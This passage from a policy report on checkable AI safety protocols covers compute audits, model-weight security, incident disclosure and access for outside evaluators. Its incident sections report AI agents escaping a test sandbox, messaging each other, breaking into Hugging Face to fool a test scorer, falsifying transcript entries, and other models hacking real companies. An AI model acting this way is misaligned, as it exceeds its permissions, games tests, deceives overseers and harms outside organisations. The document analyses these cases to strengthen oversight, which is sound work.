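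Dean and Larsen believe extra safeguards could hold the audit's error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but much too imprecise to rule out a secret training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At today's world total, that share would be at least 2 million H100s. Six percent of 2 million is 120,000 chips, enough to perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 56 days. A company-level report can show how a lab uses most of its computing power, but the inspector needs the log of individual jobs to look for a hidden model.

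The company could also do the work on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company has not done this. They recommend including the report first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement would carry real liability.

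## Securing model weights

Danger thresholds and limits on compute and loss apply to the lab that trains a model, but a thief who copies the weights can ignore them. According to the US research organisation RAND (2024), GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but anyone with the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Protection from the first snapshot

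Labs save snapshots of the weights mainly so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails, but each snapshot is also a working model. A snapshot from the last week of pretraining predicts text almost as well as the final version, and the lab has not yet trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A thief would still have to do the later training but could skip the pretraining.

Snapshots also add to the copies a lab must guard. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way attackers could reach the weights. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, but expected labs to increasingly confine weights to data centres. RAND names five settings where weights need protection: training, research, use by staff, service to customers, and installation at another organisation.

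The version of Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 made security a condition of training. Anthropic would compare a model in pretraining with its existing models. It would pause training if the new model became as capable as one that needed the company's ASL-3 security standard and that standard was not yet in place. Safeguards against misuse by customers could wait until release. Anthropic gave up this rule in February 2026, along with the rest of its pledge to pause. A shared protocol could revive the rule in a form that outsiders can check, by requiring an auditor to approve the security before a run starts. They could then compare the date of the approval with the date the run started.

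### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from labs, government and the security industry. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels (SL), each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
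| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with a second factor, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access through software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, a programme to detect insider threats |
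| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, staged attempts to steal the weights, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of defence |

Each level includes the measures of the ones below it. A lab cannot make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, since even excellent protection against hackers does not stop an employee who takes a bribe.

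RAND says these lists are guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, a limit others called unnecessary or unworkable. Two competent auditors would therefore probably agree on whether a lab had reached SL2, but might well disagree about SL4.

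### Where the labs stand in 2026

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, because the products then on sale could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A lab needs an internet connection to serve customers, but it could isolate a model that is still in training more strictly. This would make daily work somewhat harder for the researchers training it.

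No developer yet seems able to reach the top of the scale. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's review, reports Anthropic's view that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop states that exploit previously unknown flaws. Anthropic nevertheless recommends more security than it has achieved. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its policy names SL4 as a goal for the industry and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

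Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks and SL3 or SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are targets for future models and do not show how secure the company is now. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a "High" standard of security for models with High capability and lists the kinds of controls involved, including independent audits, but it does not use RAND's levels. A competitor could compare Google DeepMind's targets with Anthropic's but would have to guess how OpenAI's standard compares.

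Several groups are working on SL5, the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched what it calls "moonshot" security projects. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, these explore unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had originally promised only to launch the projects, which was easy to do, and has since set more detailed goals.

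Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the methods used to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to these methods, some of which an employee could pass on in a brief conversation. But a rival who learned the methods would still have to pay to train a model.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic has described its defences in unusual detail. In May 2025 it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed the extra protection. The security half of the standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

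The standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes some of the company's own employees, states that single out Anthropic, and about ten other groups with resources comparable to those states'.

The company introduced more than 100 new controls. Under one of them, an employee who needs access to weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Another lets only approved software run on staff devices. Security staff made up 5.2 percent of employees, just inside the standard's expected range of 5 to 10 percent. An outsider with access to the payroll could check that figure, but it is only weak evidence of how good the defences are.

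Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most experimental of the new controls. They exploit the size of the weights:

copying time = size of the weights / permitted data rate

If a model's weights take up 4 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about nine hours at 1 gigabit per second, or in 37 days at 10 megabits per second. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut the 37 days to about nine. A limit on the data rate is useful only if the lab notices the theft before the copying ends, so an auditor would have to check both the rate and how long staff take to react. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and did not say what they were.

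Until eight days before the launch, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic has not said how many employees this excludes. The two-person rule governs requests for temporary access, so it mostly restrains employees whose thefts the standard no longer covers. RAND's SL3 does include insiders. The exclusion may also weaken protection against criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account.

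Outsiders could compare the old and new wording, but they could not tell whether the company would have met the old one.

The standard has since become looser in another way. In 2025 it set out criteria that Anthropic would "need to satisfy". Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says the company found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid. The report describes ASL-3 as safeguards that "aim to be" highly protective, which means the company could fall short of that protection without breaking a rule.

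Outsiders have confirmed only parts of this. Anthropic reports that external experts audited an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company also holds several general security certificates that required audits. Its 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports. The Trust had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August report. As far as the public record shows, no independent assessor has published a finding on whether Anthropic's defences meet the ASL-3 standard.

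### What the absence of a known theft shows

A lab that has never reported a theft may have good defences or poor detection. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab may not notice. RAND notes that the most capable intruders usually stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

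RAND counts one, arguably two, leaks of leading models. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and the public learned of the leaks because someone posted the weights online. A government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

A short calculation shows how little the silence is worth. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone has stolen a lab's weights, and that a theft has a one in five chance of becoming public. If no news of a theft appears, the chance that one took place is still

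(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26

The silence has reduced the observer's estimate by only four percentage points.

Labs can also be slow to notice failures that don't involve stolen weights. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses incidents during Anthropic's tests of its models. By Anthropic's account, the earliest went undetected for about three months. The company started to review its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

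### Evidence that a protocol could demand

The absence of a known theft proves little, so a protocol has to require evidence about the defences themselves. Five kinds are available.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration audit | Which settings controlled access to the weights on the day of the audit | Copies kept elsewhere | At the next change, perhaps within hours |
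| Access logs | Who opened the weights, when, and with whose approval | Access that the system did not record | Within a day, unless new entries keep arriving |
| Penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in | Whether this team could get in with the time and access it had | Flaws that a stronger team would find | Within weeks or months, as software changes |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine was running | Machines that nobody listed | At the next restart or update |
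| Certification | That an accredited auditor found adequate procedures | Whether the procedures would stop a particular attacker | Often a year or more on paper, much sooner in practice |

A log can be empty because nothing happened or because logging was off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for traffic from its feedback contractors. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have caught. An assessor can test whether logging works by opening a decoy file without warning and checking that the event appears in the log. If the lab also sends an outside body a cryptographic hash of each day's log, nobody can change the entries later without being noticed.

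A penetration test can prove that the weights were vulnerable, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they were secure, because the result depends on how hard the testers try, as with elicitation in a danger test. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the design and code. A protocol should set the team's budget, time and initial access, and require the lab to report every test. It could also adopt the staged thefts that RAND lists under SL4. The assessor would try to move a decoy as large as the real weights out of the data centre, and record how much got out before anyone stopped the transfer.

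In hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a record of the software the machine started with, and the assessor compares this record with the approved version. The method works best with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is using it. The lab can then set its systems to release the key that decrypts the weights only to machines that pass the check. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step for weight security, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Everyone involved would also have to trust the chip maker.

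Certificates are the easiest evidence to obtain, but also the least specific. Anthropic holds certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. Companies of all kinds hold both, and neither specifies which attackers a lab must be able to stop from stealing a model. A protocol would need a common standard that names those attackers, and a rule requiring a new audit after major changes to a lab's systems.

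All five kinds of evidence are limited to what the lab declares. An assessor could approve every system the lab listed and never learn of a forgotten snapshot of the weights on a rented server.

### Confidential audits with a public verdict

Much of this evidence would also be useful to a thief. Anthropic's risk reports from February and August 2026 each describe ten security controls. In February, the company removed details from one description for public safety reasons. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it redacted caveats on six controls without identifying which six.

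These redactions are reasonable. An attacker learns little from knowing that a company uses security keys, because most careful companies do. A caveat about where a control does not apply could show the attacker where to start. But the caveats are also what a competitor or government most needs to judge the defences. This conflict helps explain why researchers gave companies low scores for weight security under the 2023 White House pledges.

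The usual solution is for an auditor to examine everything in confidence and publish only a conclusion. When accountants do a SOC 2 audit, for example, the full report goes to customers and others who agree to keep it private, and a shorter version called SOC 3 is available to everyone.

The auditor's verdict has to be specific to be very useful. A hypothetical one might read: "Between 1 and 26 February 2027, auditor B found that lab C met version 1.2 of the standard at all nine sites holding weights from run D. Three exceptions remain open, the oldest for 40 days." Other labs could see from this what the auditor covered and when, but it would not show a thief how to reach the weights. The auditor should also list any evidence it requested but did not receive.

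A failing verdict is harder to publish safely than a pass, because attackers learn from it that the lab is vulnerable. The protocol could give the lab a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to fix the problem before the verdict is published, and bar it from starting or continuing the training run until the auditor is satisfied. Publishing only the passes would not hide failures for long, since everyone would soon learn to read a missing pass as a failure.

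Auditors also create risks. A firm that the lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the signatories could pay into a common fund and assign auditors by lot. An auditor that inspected every lab would also hold a list of their weaknesses, which would make it a target. It could reduce this risk by leaving its working papers inside each lab.

Foreign governments would be the hardest to convince that a lab's weights are secure. RAND's SL4 calls for testers with experience dealing with intelligence agencies, and many such people have worked for one. A Chinese lab is unlikely to let former American intelligence officers examine its defences, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust their findings on an American lab.

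## Disclosing incidents

A thief who copies a model's weights has good reason to keep the theft secret. When a lab's own model breaks into another company's computers, the victim may notice, but often only the lab can explain what happened. Several labs had such incidents in 2026, and in many cases the public first heard about them from someone other than the lab.

### The attack on Hugging Face

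In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. To measure this, it turned off some of its usual safeguards and ran the models as agents, which take many steps towards a goal on their own. It meant to keep them in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. The agents got out and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the activity.

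The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared system, and others soon do the same | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff link it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
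| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system | Incident responders, whose leaders do not know about the agents' messages |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | OpenAI staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | After a new alert the day before, OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
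| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Once OpenAI made the connection, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day. But by then, eight weeks had passed since its own staff first saw agents on the internet.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the account left out the earlier warnings. OpenAI recognised its part in the attack only after comparing stolen credentials with a victim that had already publicly disclosed the attack. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

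Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company had gone to law enforcement before it knew whose model was responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date for that contact.

### What the outside investigation added

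OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spend six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's first account had described models trying to steal the answers to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer.

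They also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, which record what each agent thought and did. The experiments were small and the falsified entries were easy to spot, but the finding matters to anyone who plans to rely on such records as evidence.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It therefore did not cover how OpenAI had handled the warnings, and the public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what and when. It also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators reported no important removals beyond those they marked. They also said they worried that the report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders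 in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices.

### How the other incidents came out

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

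Meta's case reached the public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the incident, which also involved Irregular. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta then confirmed the incident and promised a full retrospective.

Google knew by July that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but decided the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised a real company. Google confirmed the incidents in September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them (Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*).

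| Incident | How the public learned of it | Would it have come out without the lab's disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | The victim announced the attack, and OpenAI named itself five days later | The attack did. The source probably would have, because Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic searched its records and published | Probably not. The two victims it had reached by then had noticed nothing |
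| Meta's incident | Sources told a reporter | Yes, through the sources |
| Google's three incidents | A newspaper made inquiries | Only because the newspaper asked |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, spring | Outside researchers and Reuters | Yes, because the agents had posted on public pages |
| An OpenAI agent in an Australian health statistics portal, June | The prime minister announced it after a call with OpenAI's chief executive | Unclear |

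Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known about the German case for weeks. In the Australian case, the prime minister complained about OpenAI's delay, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

Of the six entries, only Anthropic's incidents came to light mainly because a lab chose to look for them and publish what it found. Even that search began because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, which it did five days after the victim had. One honest disclosure can evidently lead to others, but a protocol cannot depend on a lab volunteering the first one.

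OpenAI also disclosed an incident involving Irregular's tests, which means all four labs have had one. A fault at a shared supplier can affect every lab that uses it, so a lab should report incidents to the other signatories as well as to a regulator. Sharing technical details of this kind carries little antitrust risk.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require AI developers to report incidents, or soon will.

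| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The same | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
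| Recipient | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publicity | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | No general duty to publish |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but signatories use it to meet a binding duty that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 |

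At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" of the state's law, Mission Local reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

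Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified transcripts, which became public sixteen days after the hearing, make the case for deception much stronger. The last condition is still a serious obstacle, because people can reasonably disagree about whether one attack with limited damage shows that a catastrophe is more likely.

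The EU's code seems a better fit, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. However, its reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which in this case was 20 July. Lawyers could also argue over whether the code covers a research model that was never on the market, though a commercially available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack.

These rules mostly do not cover incidents that harm nobody outside the lab. A developer in California does not have to report stolen weights as an incident unless someone is hurt. It also would not have had to report the agents' notes to one another in May, unless the notes met the test for deception. Large developers must send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. But these summaries are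 confidential, and a developer could leave out an event that it did not consider relevant. By contrast, American laboratories must report a release of anthrax even if nobody falls ill.

OpenAI asked California in August to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed in Congress, might not close the gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would not require reports of events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where most of the summer's known incidents happened.

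In September 2026 the United States and China announced a hotline for AI incidents. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese power company, for example, a call could keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and for eight weeks OpenAI's leadership did not grasp what its agents were doing. Nuclear safety also depends on what the operator reports. In 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Later that year governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border. A hotline for AI would be more useful if states had a similar duty to notify each other of incidents and labs had a duty to tell their governments.

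### A clause that outsiders could check

Google did not disclose its incidents because it judged them harmless. OpenAI called the German case a "misalignment incident", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, which leaves open whether a rule about security incidents would have covered it. A checkable definition should therefore depend on observable events, with no judgement about how bad they were. For example:

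A lab must report any event in which a model used a network, machine, account or communication channel outside the written permissions for its task, entered an outsider's system without the owner's consent, or altered a record of its own actions.

The lab would have to write down the permissions before the run. The clause covers outsiders' systems because a lab could otherwise grant very broad permissions. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for some hacking tests in July, and Willison notes that the institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. The clause should bind outside testers too, as this case shows.

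A definition this wide will produce many reports, most of them about minor events. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a wide range of events can trigger a short report, and a narrower range can trigger a detailed one. Near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet, could go into a monthly total. They are worth counting because an agent made such an attempt on 8 May, more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

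A disclosure deadline means little if the lab decides when the count begins. The 15-day rule for drug reactions has this weakness, and the Hugging Face dates show how much the starting point matters.

| The clock starts when | Date | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents on the internet | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| On-call staff link an alert to a test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
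| Responders find a compromised system | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The break-in began on 11 July. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report before then if counted from any of the first three starting points, but a 15-day deadline would have done so only if counted from the first. A report might not have prevented the attack, but someone outside OpenAI could have asked why the tests were continuing.

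The reporting period should start at the first alert or staff observation, whoever sees it. The lab could send a brief notice within 72 hours, withdraw it if the alert proves false, and file a full report later. OpenAI now has a similar internal rule for the most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. An assessor could check compliance from timestamps.

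The protocol should require labs to keep time-stamped logs for at least a year, stored where the models cannot reach them. Most of the transcripts the METR team worked from were missing a little activity, and OpenAI could not supply the time of each action within the time available. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had edited the board. Anthropic could find a three-month-old incident only because it still had the records.

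Arnold and Llerena point out that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary in an incident report. They list questions that a better report would answer, including how the company detected the event, how long that took, which safeguards were off, whether similar events had happened before, and when testing will resume. If every lab answered the same questions on a common form, others could compare the answers. The full form can stay confidential, but the lab should tell the affected organisation about the incident as soon as it identifies who was affected.

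People familiar with the Meta and German incidents talked to reporters, which is a risky way to raise a concern. The new whistleblower protections in California's law mainly cover employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under a shared protocol, any employee or contractor should be able to file the common form directly with the outside body. The labs would have to promise not to retaliate and to waive confidentiality agreements for such reports.

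### Why a long list can be a good sign

The number of incidents a lab reports depends on how many happen and how many it notices:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected and reported

Suppose lab A has 40 incidents and reports 90 percent of them, while lab B has 100 and reports 20 percent. Lab A's list has 36 entries and lab B's has 20, so the safer lab looks worse. Similarly, the rising number of accident reports from American pathogen laboratories could reflect more accidents or more complete reporting.

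KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind and Meta could have had incidents without disclosing them, and Google's three had already happened by then. METR documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR could do this because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and information, so a lab that refused access would have added no cases to the total.

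The protocol should penalize labs for hiding incidents, reporting them late, or failing to fix known problems. If it penalized them for reporting many incidents, they would make their monitoring less sensitive. Labs should also report how many runs they monitored, since three incidents in 1,000 runs would be much more worrying than three in 141,006.

### Testing whether the list is complete

Serious incidents are so rare that reading a random sample of logs is unlikely to reveal whether a lab has left any off its list. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, and an assessor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. Software would have to screen every run first, and people would then have to check a sample of the runs it flagged and of those it passed. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI for this kind of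 reading and found that it made errors they did not catch for some time.

Starting from traces that incidents leave elsewhere is more efficient. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the transcript in which each was written, and concluded that their set of transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An assessor could do the same with a lab's network records by sampling, at random, connections that broke the written permissions and looking for each one on the incident list. If all 100 connections in a sample were on the list, the assessor could be about 95 percent confident that the lab had left out fewer than 3 percent of such connections (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

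Two independent searches can also help estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose a lab lists 30 incidents, and an assessor working separately finds 20, of which 12 are on the lab's list. The lab caught 60 percent of the incidents the assessor found, which suggests a total of about 50 (30 / 0.6). The real number is probably higher, because incidents that are hard for the lab to notice are likely to be hard for the assessor to notice too.

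The assessor could also plant test events. A scripted program, not an AI model, would imitate an agent that opens a forbidden account or leaves a message for another agent. The assessor would tell only one or two people at the lab, who could step in if the test caused trouble. If the lab reported 18 of 20 planted events, its estimated reporting rate for such events would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 68 to 99 percent. The assessor would then check the alert logs for the two unreported events. If there was no alert, the lab's monitoring failed. If there was an alert but no report, the failure was in how people responded, as it was at OpenAI in June.

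Planted events test only for behaviour that the assessor has thought of, and staff who learn to recognise them could report them and hide the real incidents. The assessor would have to vary the planted events and reveal which ones they were only after the reporting deadline.

All these tests use records that the lab supplies, so they would miss an incident in a run that the lab never declared. Outsiders can sometimes find such incidents. After the German case, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced agents that were apparently OpenAI's to a dozen more websites, according to Fortune (2026). The group could do this because the agents had left messages and other traces on public sites. Agents that stay inside a lab's own network leave no such traces.

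## Access for outside evaluators

Most of the checks proposed so far need an outsider to enter the lab, for example, to time how quickly a training job stops, or to plant a test event and see whether anyone reports it. At present the lab decides who comes in and what they see. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. METR's first large report since then contains findings that nobody could have reached from outside, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for them before publication.

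### What each grade of access can confirm

An assessor may get anything from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the lab's offices.

| Access | What an assessor can confirm | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the released model refuses dangerous requests | What it could do without its safeguards, and every unreleased model |
| Model without safeguards | That the model has a dangerous ability | Whether the lab is training a stronger model, and any ability this one conceals |
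| Weights and training records | How the lab trained the model, and whether further training brings out more ability | Records that the lab left out |
| Staff and internal systems | Whether safety controls run as described, and whether employees' accounts match the documents | Whatever changes after the visit |
| Continuing presence | When the lab learned of a problem, and what it did next | Work that managers conceal from most of their own staff |

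A customer account is little use for checking a training protocol, because the run is over by the time the product is released. Evaluators can learn much more about dangerous abilities from a model without safeguards, since when a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it. With access to the weights, they can also confirm that the lab has given them the model it registered. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators also need the lab's code, documentation and internal test results, partly because these help them design better tests.

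Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the lab's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI's own timeline supports it, since the agents began leaving each other notes during training and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

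Reading a lab's documents can still be worthwhile. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the company counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

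A reviewer who works only from documents has little protection against a dishonest lab. Anthropic supplied both the full and the redacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer who tried to game the review.

Access to internal systems lets an evaluator test claims directly. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October, also found gaps, and OpenAI has since made changes.

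### Amodei's plan and the banking precedent

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out a three-step plan for slowing AI development. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

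Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. US regulators station examiners at the largest banks, where they work alongside employees. Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that these examiners are there only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. The objection is sound, because a bank cannot refuse examiners access to its books, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. If METR judged a safety case inadequate, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic could still continue the training run.

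The comparison is also imperfect because bank examiners report to their agency and keep most of what they find confidential. Competing labs would learn little from an evaluator who worked that way.

Legal powers do not guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. An access clause should specify what happens when an evaluator finds a problem, for example that the lab must halt the run until it has dealt with it.

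Amodei has since moved closer to the critics on the need for law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must have the models tested and audited.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
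5. The frontier as a whole must advance at a controlled pace.

If Congress adopted the third principle, a lab could no longer end an evaluator's access whenever it liked. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time.

### The terms at Anthropic

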